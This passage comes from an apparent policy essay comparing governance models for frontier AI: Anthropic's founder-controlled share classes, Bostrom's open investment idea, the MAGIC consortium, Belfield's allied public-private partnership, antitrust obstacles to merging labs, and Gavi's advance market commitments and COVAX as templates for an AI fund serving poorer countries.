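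Anthropic uses a different arrangement with a similar effect. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and IBTimes Australia describe its classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | One share with 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share that elects and removes a majority of the board |
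| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few issues |

Amazon and Google together own 28.4 per cent of Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026), but their Class N shares carry no votes, which leaves more of the vote for other shareholders. Buyers in the offering got about 7 per cent of the shares and, by a rough calculation, 6 or 7 per cent of the general vote, so their votes were nearly in proportion to their investment.

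Even if every other shareholder voted against the founders, the founders' single Class F share would outvote them. A government that bought 5 per cent of the Class A shares would have about 2.5 per cent of the general vote and no right to a seat on the board. Intelsat's members also accepted weighted votes, but three or four of them could often combine to block a decision. Ordinary shareholders will take part financially but have very little say in what the company tries to do, although the founders wrote in their prospectus that everyone who owns the stock "becomes part of that effort" (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic IPO live updates*, 2026).

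A reasonable argument for founder control is that it protects a company's mission from activist investors. Bostrom worries that they could force a listed company to put profit first, for example when it wanted to give up revenue for ethical reasons. Anthropic's trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses four of the company's seven directors. This is close to the stronger corporate governance that Bostrom's model calls for, and may be better for safety than control by ordinary shareholders. The founders' majority can also end. If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F share lapses.

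Bostrom also notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes in large American companies for the people whose money they invest. He compares this to citizens delegating power to elected politicians. The comparison is rather weak because voters can remove a government, while people in a pension scheme often cannot choose who manages it.

These arguments make founder control look like a reasonable way to run a company, but it doesn't give the rest of the world a way to govern AGI. Foreign governments that want a say would have to get it through regulation or a treaty.

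### What a host state can do

All of an investor's rights depend on the country where the company is based. Bostrom expects the host government to keep broad powers over safety while giving up the power to seize the company, but a safety measure could be hard to distinguish from a seizure. If the United States halted an unsafe model for a year, foreign shareholders might lose billions of dollars and call it expropriation. If a treaty required the government to compensate them, it might hesitate to halt the model. The investor protections would therefore need an explicit exception for safety, which a hostile government could try to abuse.

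The remote keys could be abused, as could the kill switches in Forethought's plan. A group of foreign governments could threaten to shut down the data centres to win an unrelated dispute.

Events in 2026 showed that a government can seriously harm a company without taking it over. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of its models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched them off for every customer, then restored them once the government lifted the restrictions. The company warned investors that something similar could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

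Amazon and Google already owned large stakes when this happened. This counts somewhat against Bostrom's hope that powerful investors will protect an AI company from its government, though the government might have gone further without them. The company got more protection from the courts. In August a federal court ruled that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

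Investors do not seem to have been frightened. They wanted to buy several times the number of shares on sale in the November offering, and the price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion if everyone entitled to new shares received them. Bostrom can fairly take this as a sign that people still trust American property law. But investors were judging how the government would treat a successful software company, and they may have given little thought to how it would behave if AGI could decide a war.

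### Rivals who cannot buy

Wide ownership would not by itself slow a race to AGI. Bostrom suggests that a rival power with shares in the leading company might race less hard, because it would receive something even if it lost. Suppose two countries are competing, and the winner's project will be worth $10 trillion and the loser's nothing. A rival with no shares in the other project gains $10 trillion by winning rather than losing. If it owned 20 per cent, the limit Bostrom suggests, it would get $2 trillion for losing, so winning would still be worth $8 trillion more. The shares would reduce its financial reason to race by only a fifth, and they would do nothing to reassure a government whose main fear was military defeat.

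Bostrom accepts that shares are not enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects. He thinks they might be enough if everyone came to believe that racing was extremely dangerous. Fear of disaster would then be a government's main reason to stop, but a share of the profits could make it easier to explain the decision to its own public.

Under OGI-N, racing between companies in the same country could get worse. More shareholders would give a company more money to spend on compute, and a listed company has to explain disappointing results to investors every quarter. Investors who owned shares in every leading company would have less reason to care which one won, but Anthropic's ordinary shareholders could not force it to slow down. Bostrom answers that the government could regulate all of the companies or license only one. Either policy might work regardless of who owns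 the shares.

The 2026 listings did not even give China the chance to become a large shareholder. Several banks refused orders for Anthropic's offering from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, or told them they were very unlikely to receive shares, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Reportedly Closed To China, Hong Kong Buyers, Mirroring SpaceX Playbook*. The banks cited the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on trade in defence technology. The prospectus did not state such a ban, and the report relied on unnamed sources, but SpaceX's banks were reportedly told in June to bar the same buyers.

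Some investors looked for a way round. A family office linked to a Chinese technology founder placed an order through a trust in the British Virgin Islands, though it was unclear whether it would get any shares. Others may be able to buy on the open market now that trading has begun. A small holding through an offshore trust might make its owner richer, but it would do little to reassure the Chinese government that it had a stake in American AI.

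American regulators could also obstruct a large, open stake. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body that reviews foreign purchases, can block a foreign buyer from gaining control of an American company or limit the buyer's votes and access to information. Bostrom anticipated this and suggested special waivers for investors from countries on bad terms with the United States. The American government would have to offer those waivers to the country it was most determined to beat, and it would probably do so only as part of a wider agreement on AI.

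## Joint laboratories: MAGIC, the allied partnership and a merger of the labs

Bostrom would leave frontier AI with the companies that already build it. Other proposals would move it into one joint laboratory or project, and they differ greatly in how large a role they leave private companies. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would take all frontier work away from companies. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would make companies partners in a project led by the United States. The leading labs could also merge or work under one body, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly described to his staff in October 2026.

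### What CERN offers as a model

Advocates of a joint laboratory usually cite CERN. Twelve European states founded it in the 1950s, when particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. Each member state has one vote on its council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield points out that CERN built one accelerator at a time, so its members could judge each one before paying for a larger one.

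Frontier AI also faces rising costs, but the comparison with CERN is weaker in other respects. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. A frontier AI laboratory could hardly promise either, because its models would have military uses and it could not safely publish their weights. Belfield concludes that a joint laboratory with China is neither feasible nor desirable because the risk of espionage would be too high.

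CERN also had no companies to displace, because nobody was making money from particle collisions when it was founded in 1954. Its founders therefore did not have to decide how to treat shareholders.

### MAGIC: one permitted developer

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose a single laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Signatory states would ban all other training runs above a compute limit and require cloud providers to stop them. They would also check each other's enforcement and keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from countries that refused to sign or broke the rules.

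The suggested limit was 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the one in Forethought's draft treaty. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twenty times the MAGIC limit. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example, which needed about 290 days to reach Forethought's limit, would reach this one in seven hours, and 1,000 of those chips would reach it in 29 days. Inspectors would therefore have to watch far more companies than under the Forethought plan. Under the proposal, the limit would also fall over time, as better methods let developers do more with less compute.

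The laboratory's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that were equally capable but provably safe. They would build something stronger only if they succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that there is little evidence for safer designs yet, and that they may perform worse. The possible loss of performance is a good reason for the ban on competitors, because customers would otherwise buy the more capable unsafe system. But nobody knows how to prove that a large general-purpose model is safe, so the laboratory might go for years without building one. Its first products would be narrower scientific tools and discoveries, such as medical treatments, which it could share with every member at almost no extra cost.

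The laboratory would have no internet connection. Its scientists would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for leaks. They could not do similar work elsewhere after leaving. The authors suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, and cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. It's an odd example, because Soviet spies infiltrated it. Belfield names Klaus Fuchs as perhaps the most important of them.

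Isolation would also make some faults harder to find. The authors quote the chief executive of Anthropic as saying that a developer has to release a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do. They mean this as a criticism of today's models, but it would apply equally to a laboratory that couldn't release a model until it had proved the model safe.

MAGIC would be a consortium of states, with no company members. Firms that make narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could carry on as before. A company like OpenAI would have to stop training its main product and would probably lose many of its researchers to the laboratory. The MAGIC proposal compares the ban to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the makers of those chemicals had a substitute to sell, while a frontier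 developer would be left with narrow or much smaller models.

Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately do not address whether states would agree to the ban or what laws would enforce it. They propose starting with national bans in the United States and a few other countries, then turning these into a treaty. They give no voting rule, no formula for dividing the benefits and no compensation for existing companies. These omissions are understandable in a short paper, but they include most of what a government or company would want to know before agreeing. A poor member like State E would depend on a promise of fair shares without knowing how many votes it would have to enforce that promise.

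### Four institutions that depend on each other

Belfield starts from a world where companies still build frontier AI and regulators gradually learn more about it. He proposes four institutions, and the joint project is the last and most ambitious.

In the first stage, companies would notify national regulators before a large training run, describe their own security, report their data centres and share the results of safety tests. Companies might later need the regulators' approval for each run and release.

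An International AI Agency would then align these national systems and check that they worked. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards for civil nuclear material and sends inspectors to verify compliance. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and wider access to the technology.

A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate with the agency. Members would export large numbers of the best chips only to countries the agency had found compliant, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material. Belfield thinks this could work because a handful of companies, all in the United States or allied countries, control the most important steps in making chips. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long.

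The fourth institution is an allied public-private partnership to train frontier models. Governments and companies would share its funding, risk and control, though not equally.

The foundations for this have weakened since Belfield wrote. He started from a US executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In October 2026 the US government still relied on voluntary tests before release, according to Inc. Russia.

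### Who would bring what to the partnership

The investing states would be the United States and democratic allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and France.

| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| US government | Leadership, land, permits, power supply and security |
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Money and the chip supply chain |
| Britain and Canada | Money, researchers and close intelligence ties |
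| Chip designers and makers, such as Nvidia and TSMC | The next generation of chips |
| Cloud providers, such as Microsoft and Amazon | Experience of running very large clusters |
| AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Staff and methods for training models |

Belfield also says allies could offer cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. But for security he would put the clusters in the United States, where they could not use French electricity.

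Belfield's main analogy is the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin led the work, with subcontractors in several countries, and allied governments joined in three tiers. Governments in higher tiers paid more and got more of the technology, more chances for their firms to bid, and earlier delivery. Belfield acknowledges that the programme became notorious for delays and for costing too much.

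The US government would make the final decisions. Belfield considered giving members votes but thought this would risk deadlock, or decisions that went against Washington. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, object afterwards and leave if they were unhappy. The right to leave would lose value as the project advanced, because an ally that left would give up access to the best models just as they became most important. Forethought's plan would give allies much more power, since any four of its eight allied founders could block a major decision.

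Including allies would still have some benefits. The US government would have to explain large training runs to them and produce evidence that the runs were safe. A president would also find it harder to plan a surprise attack with the system if several governments knew what the system was doing. Belfield thinks this could reassure China a little.

### From a pilot to most of the frontier

The partnership would grow in five stages. The members would first agree on funding, sites and private partners, and make an advance market commitment (a binding promise to buy a product once a company supplies it) for the next generation of chips. They would need this commitment because other customers would already have ordered the current chips.

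In the pilot, the partnership would build a cluster and train a frontier model, with risk assessments before, during and after the run. Users in member countries could reach the model through a central API. Or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access to it. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. The International AI Agency would check that nobody copied the weights or retrained the model for dangerous work.

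If the pilot went well, the members would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. They would then start to absorb the remaining private and national projects. Under Belfield's plan, companies could still train frontier models, but chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to no one else. A company that stayed out could buy those chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. In the last stage, the partnership would give rivals such as China enough information, and perhaps access for inspectors, to support an arms-control agreement.

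A company that wanted to stay independent would always be training on older chips than its main competitor, so the result would not be very different from a ban. Chip makers might object too. Nvidia can now sell to several rich companies that bid against each other, but it would then have one buyer that could press for lower prices.

The pilot could go ahead without the agency or the chips agreement, but the later stages probably could not. A developer that couldn't get new chips in the United States could move its training to a country outside the agreement that could still import them. Without inspectors, members would also have to trust each other not to misuse the weights. The agency would provide most of the international oversight, since the partnership would answer mainly to Washington.

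Belfield ranks an allied project against private and purely national ones on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and he does not claim they settle the question. Ranking last for feasibility matters a lot, because the project has to get started before it can have any of the other six qualities.

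A joint laboratory has probably become less feasible since Belfield made his forecast. He expected a frontier run in 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which would make companies glad to share the cost. But Infobae reports that in September 2026 OpenAI backed a plan for 10 gigawatts and $500 billion of investment, and Anthropic's commitments were larger. Companies have found far more private money than he expected, so governments would need to offer them something other than help with the cost.

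He also says little about the rest of the world. In a footnote he suggests that poorer countries might strike a deal for access, perhaps in return for their data or for preventing misuse on their territory, and says their bargaining power needs more research.

### Altman's three paths

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told OpenAI employees at a meeting about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. The report relied on people familiar with the meeting.

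One path was an international inspectorate, similar to the IAEA, that would audit powerful systems and track compute and energy use. OpenAI suggested such a body in May 2023. The inspectorate would need the cooperation of every country that builds frontier models, including China.

Another proposal was the "Demis plan", which Altman named after Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The big labs would merge or work under a single body similar to CERN, and that body would supply models to member countries.

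The last was the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. One developer would build AI that could improve itself, and would gain enough economic power to cut its rivals off from chips or, in Altman's phrase, "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman called this path terrible, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, and reportedly included it only for completeness.

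According to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*, Altman appeared to support the inspectorate. Inc. Russia adds that OpenAI's leaders want to settle on a position within a year. Altman also told his staff that there were hardly any workable ideas for slowing development and that OpenAI could not risk losing ground to its rivals. These statements do not suggest that he is preparing to merge the company.

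### What Hassabis has actually proposed

Hassabis has talked about CERN for years, but in rather general terms. In an interview quoted in Financial Express' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer*, he said that ideally the best scientists would have worked together on the last stages of AGI in a "CERN-like effort", even if this had taken a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, people would have benefited from specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. He thought commercial competition after ChatGPT's release had made this impossible.

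At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. He said he thought so, and described an international equivalent of CERN that would also involve philosophers, social scientists and economists. But he added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be useless without worldwide agreement on at least some minimum standards, according to the newsletter extract in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He had been pessimistic about such agreement in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), citing the world's poor record on climate.

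*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that Hassabis wants cooperation between companies and researchers, and between countries, in the final steps to AGI. In these statements, Hassabis neither asks companies to merge nor describes a body that would supply models to member states. Altman may have added those details himself or heard them from Hassabis in private.

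By the summer of 2026 Hassabis was asking for much less. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his plan for an industry-funded standards body under the US government that would test models before release. According to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026), he compared the body's eventual international role to the IAEA's in talks before he stepped down as chief executive in August. His 2026 proposal was therefore closer to the inspectorate Altman favoured than to the plan Altman named after him.

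OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a standards body, which Infobae presents as a smaller version of the merger. This seems wrong, because the companies would still be competitors if the body tested their models.

### What would remain of the companies

The reports about the "Demis plan" mention both a merger and a shared body, which would affect companies very differently. After a merger, the old labs would disappear and shareholders would own part of one new organisation. Under a shared body, each company could keep its staff and owners but would give up some control over what it built and who could use it.

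| Design | Who trains frontier models | What an AI developer keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The treaty laboratory | Narrow systems and small models | All frontier training |
| Allied partnership, pilot | The partnership and the companies | Its own models and customers | Some staff time and know-how |
| Allied partnership, final stages | Mostly the partnership | A share of the profits, and smaller models | First use of the newest chips |
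| Shared body | The labs, under common direction | Its owners and probably its staff | Some control over research and sales |
| Full merger | One new laboratory | Its investors' stake in the new laboratory | Its separate existence |

The partnership would preserve the most at first. It would also be the easiest to join without knowing where it would lead, since a developer might agree to the pilot and find a few years later that it could no longer buy the chips it needed.

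### Competition law

A merger of the leading labs would give competition regulators a very clear case against it. In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. If four labs each had a quarter of the market, the total would be 4 × 25² = 2,500. If two of them merged, it would be 3,750, and if all four merged, it would be 10,000, the maximum. Under guidelines from 2023, American agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the total by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The labs could argue that the real market is wider and includes Chinese and open models, but they would need a very strong argument.

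If the companies stayed separate but worked under a shared body, the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade would matter more. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a genuine joint venture against the harm to competition, and Congress has required this approach for joint research since 1984. Rivals could probably do safety research together. An agreement to delay their models, or to decide together who could buy them, would be legally much riskier because it would limit what customers could get.

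Good intentions might not protect companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they told a court that safety required them to stop competing. They could describe worse dangers than the engineers did, but they would probably still need help from Congress.

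The Defense Production Act offers a narrower way around antitrust law. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives the companies a legal defence against antitrust suits over what they do under them. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The act might protect a shared body, though probably not a full merger, and it would not bind European regulators. European law can exempt an agreement that promotes technical progress and gives consumers a fair share of the gain, but not one that eliminates competition for a substantial part of the products in question. An agreement that left a single supplier of frontier models would struggle to qualify.

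MAGIC would have less trouble with competition law, because governments would impose its monopoly by law. The allied partnership falls in between. Belfield leaves competition law out of his discussion of regulation, but if Nvidia agreed to sell its best chips only to the partnership, it would invite lawsuits from other companies that wanted them. His fourth stage would probably need legislation, though he presents it as a matter of allocating chips.

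### What investors would want

Belfield thinks governments are very unlikely to take over the labs instead. Paying the market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing the companies would bring years of lawsuits. Employees receive much of their pay in shares, so the people the project needed most would be among those who lost money. His partnership would let companies and investors profit from the work, which is the main reason he expects them to take part willingly.

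In a merger, the investors would have to agree on how much each lab was worth. Suppose three labs are competing for a prize of $10 trillion and the losers get nothing. Each lab's investors believe their lab has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so they value its independence at $5 trillion. Together, the three groups want $15 trillion, so no division of the $10 trillion will satisfy them all.

Fear of a disaster could close the gap. If all the investors thought the race had a one-in-three chance of ending in a catastrophe that destroyed the prize, and that a merged lab would avoid it, each lab's independence would be worth only $3.3 trillion to them, and an equal split would be just enough. But they would have to be very worried about the race and very confident in the merged lab, and the investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November were evidently not that worried.

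A merged lab could also charge higher prices, which would increase its profits. That would make the deal easier for investors to accept but much harder to defend to a competition regulator.

The companies' existing structures would add complications. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which would have to hand over the lab behind many of its products. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of its general vote. Whoever took over the companies' huge compute contracts would have to pay for them.

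### One laboratory and its mistakes

Belfield admits that his partnership could reduce perhaps four frontier projects to one and so could suppress different approaches to training. Forethought had made a similar point about rivals watching each other. How much is lost depends on which kind of mistake one worries about.

Suppose that four labs have models with the same dangerous flaw, and that each has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. If their tests are independent, the chance that all four miss it is under 1 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single lab. Now suppose that each lab has an independent 10 per cent chance of carelessly releasing a dangerous model. The chance that at least one of the four does so is 34 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single lab.

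Several labs are therefore better than a merged lab at noticing danger, but worse at holding back. The numbers are invented, though, and real labs use similar methods, so they would miss many of the same flaws. A merged lab could keep rival teams inside it or let outside inspectors test its models, but the teams would have the same employer, and the inspectors would have no comparable model elsewhere to check the lab's claims against.

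A closed laboratory would also lose the testing that public users provide. Hassabis, who regrets that AI left the lab so early, told Abram that even good internal tests cannot replace millions of people trying a system. The partnership could keep some of this benefit by selling access in member countries, but MAGIC would keep much less.

### Why a company would join

The rival labs have distrusted each other from the beginning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says that Elon Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI partly because they feared Hassabis would have too much power if DeepMind built AGI first. He cited emails from a lawsuit as support, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic. Merging the three labs would mean asking their leaders to accept the concentration of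 power that two of the labs were founded to avoid, and finding someone to run the merged lab.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. One weakness of this promise is that OpenAI would decide for itself whether a project qualified.

Better security could be another reason to join. Belfield cites the research organisation RAND's five-level security scale and says that no AI company had reached even the third level in 2024. The top levels, meant to keep out hostile states, would require intrusive background checks, limits on foreign travel and work in windowless rooms without personal phones. No company would want to be the only one imposing these conditions on its staff while its competitors hired normally. A joint project could impose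 them on everyone and have the government pay for much of the security.

Companies might also want more predictable treatment. After the export restrictions of June 2026, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating without any established procedure, according to Axios. A partnership with written terms would improve on that. But companies would probably prefer a standards body, which would offer some of the same predictability and let them keep their models, investors and independence. Hassabis told Axios that the heads of the other major labs agreed at a high level with his proposal for such a body.

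A lab that expects to lose the race has much more to gain from a merger than the leader does. If only the weaker labs joined, the leader could carry on alone and the joint laboratory would have no monopoly. Belfield answers that even the leader needs the next generation of chips. For this to make the leader join, governments would have to be willing to withhold those chips from the world's most successful AI company, which would then not really be joining by choice.

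## Buying and distributing AI for poorer countries: the Frontier AI Collaborative and Gavi

If companies stay separate, they will keep choosing their own customers, and poorer countries will seldom be the most profitable ones. An international fund could buy AI on those countries' behalf. In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed one called the Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would buy access to existing systems or pay developers to build new ones, then distribute them to people the market serves badly. Unlike MAGIC, it would not close any laboratories.

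Several of the authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which would probably be among the fund's suppliers. They nevertheless doubt whether the fund would help poor people more than spending the same aid money in other ways.

### Two purposes

The Collaborative's first purpose would be to help people whom AI developers serve poorly. Companies may build systems that handle some languages badly or reflect values that a society does not share, and they may charge more than poor countries can pay. They may also restrict access to a model to protect their secrets, leaving outside programmers unable to build useful services on it. The Collaborative would pool money from its members and aid programmes, negotiate with developers, and set affordable prices. It would ask local businesses, charities and governments what people needed, and pay for education and infrastructure.

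The second purpose is political and more speculative. Besides rewarding countries that accept safety rules, a neutral coalition with strong AI of its own could make it less dangerous for any one country to fall behind in a race. Its experts could study new threats early, and it could use its systems to repair security holes in critical infrastructure, detect disinformation or check whether others were obeying the rules.

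A clinic can probably use a cheap model some way behind the frontier, but the political purpose needs one close to the best available, which would cost far more and do much more damage if it leaked. It is therefore not obvious that one body should try to meet both needs.

### Who sits on Gavi's board

Gavi, founded in 2000, is the best-developed model for the buying side. It lists 28 board seats: 18 for governments and organisations, nine for independent members and one for the chief executive.

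| Member | Seats |
|---|---|
| Donor governments | 5 |
| Governments of countries that receive vaccines | 5 |
| World Health Organization, UNICEF and World Bank | 3 |
| Gates Foundation | 1 |
| Vaccine makers, one from rich and one from developing countries | 2 |
| Civil society and research institutes | 2 |
| Independent members | 9 |
| Chief executive | 1 |

Recipients and donors have five seats each, however little the recipients have paid in. State E, which had no vote in the invented consortium, would at least share a representative here. The donors divide their seats according to what each has pledged. Ravelo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in January that the United States had lost its place because it had made no pledge for the current period.

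Equal numbers have not settled how much influence recipient countries have. According to the minutes of a March committee meeting, members wanted a coming review to consider how to give these countries a stronger voice without necessarily making the board larger (Gavi, 2026).

The vaccine makers' seats are harder to defend. Two votes aren't enough to control the board, but they let suppliers help govern an organization that buys from them. An AI fund would also need developers' technical knowledge, but it could get this through an advisory committee without giving developers votes.

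### A price agreed before the factories existed

A small country that buys vaccines alone has little bargaining power. Gavi combines the demand of many countries, and UNICEF invites offers from manufacturers and signs the contracts. Recipient governments pay part of the price and lose Gavi's support as they become richer.

Combining orders does not help much if nobody has built enough factories. A factory is expensive, but once it exists, each extra dose costs little. A buyer can then refuse to pay much more than the cost of that dose, and the company may accept because some income is better than none. A company that foresees this will build a smaller factory, or none for poor countries. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and an advance market commitment deals with it by fixing the terms before the company invests.

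Gavi tried this with a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The bacterium was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007, six donors pledged $1.5 billion: Italy $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. The scheme opened in 2009 with a target of 200 million doses a year.

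According to Gavi, a manufacturer had to promise to supply a share of that target for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it got the same share of the fund, paid as an extra $3.50 for each of its early doses. An independent committee first had to confirm that the vaccine met the technical requirements. The World Bank held the donors' money.

A company that promised 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, was entitled to $375 million. At $3.50 a dose, that money lasted for about 107 million doses, or 21 per cent of the 500 million the company would supply over the ten years. The company received $7 for each of those doses and at most $3.50 for each of the rest. Its revenue could reach $2.125 billion, an average of $4.25 a dose.

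Gavi's scheme cleverly tied each company's share of the fund to the volume it promised, so a company that promised half as much could get only half as much. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), by three economists who helped design the scheme, explains that a simple bonus on each dose would have let a single supplier with a small factory eventually collect the whole $1.5 billion.

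### What $1.5 billion bought

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were receiving the vaccine. By 2018, nearly half the children in the 73 countries had completed the course, a higher proportion than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives.

It is less clear how many of those lives the commitment saved, since Gavi would probably have bought the vaccine anyway. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over much the same period without a commitment. In Gavi's countries, pneumococcal coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised against pneumococcus. But this compares only two vaccines, and Kremer and colleagues accept that nobody has a valid counterfactual.

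The final evaluation, summarised by Gavi, drew on interviews with 71 experts and used three other vaccines for comparison. It found that the scheme had increased supply and probably raised coverage. It found no evidence of faster research, and little price competition. There were serious shortages in the first three or four years.

Those shortages are central to *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity MSF (Doctors Without Borders). MSF says supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. This delayed the vaccine in 23 countries, and an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it. MSF blames early forecasts for underestimating demand, whereas Gavi's evaluation calls the forecasts structurally optimistic. Both could be right about different years. Forecasting would be even harder for an AI fund, which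 can't estimate demand from the number of births.

MSF also objects to who got the money. Pfizer and GSK, which already had vaccines on the market or in late trials, received $1.238 billion, or 82 per cent of the fund. The Serum Institute of India, the first manufacturer from a developing country to receive money from the fund, got $75 million in 2020. By then, Pfizer and GSK had lowered their prices only modestly, to as little as $2.90 a dose, while the Serum Institute reportedly planned to charge $2.

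Kremer and colleagues answer that the price had to be high enough to make companies take part, which may be well above the cost of making a dose. If the companies had refused, children would have died, so offering too much was a less serious mistake than offering too little. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if the risk of refusal at $2 was only 4 per cent. Gavi's price was also far below the $12 or more that lower-income countries in the Americas paid and the $137 that the US government paid. But Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less.

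Their defence works best for the first contracts, when nobody knew whether any company would sign. It is a much weaker reason for keeping production costs secret, and MSF's demand that suppliers disclose them seems reasonable.

The original scheme did nothing to help developing countries make the vaccine themselves. Gavi has since started a $1 billion programme to support manufacturing in Africa, and its board approved another $189 million for it, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. An AI fund that only bought subscriptions would similarly leave its recipients as customers with no way to build the product.

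### COVAX and the front of the queue

The pneumococcal fund's task was easy in one respect, because rich countries already had the vaccine and were not competing for the same doses. Gavi's task was much harder during Covid-19, because every government wanted a vaccine at once.

Gavi ran COVAX with the World Health Organization and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine research. Rich countries could buy vaccines through COVAX with their own money, while donors would pay for 92 poorer countries. According to MSF, the commitment covering those poorer countries drew heavily on the pneumococcal scheme. COVAX aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that, reaching its billionth dose in mid-January 2022. By then many rich countries were giving third doses, while fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first.

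COVAX was late partly because it had to raise money before it could place orders. Britain signed a contract with Pfizer in July 2020. COVAX signed one in January 2021, for up to 40 million doses, and reached an agreement with Moderna only in May. Rich governments had ordered directly from the companies, and several had bought enough to vaccinate their populations more than twice over. These governments had also paid for much of the research and the factories, and companies generally served their early customers first.

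COVAX then relied heavily on the Serum Institute for its early doses. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government held back exports, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. Rich countries donated some of their surplus, but often at short notice and close to the expiry date.

These decisions were bad for the world but politically sensible for the people who made them, because a prime minister who sent doses abroad while voters were dying at home would soon have lost office. It would be unwise to design an AI fund that relies on governments behaving better next time.

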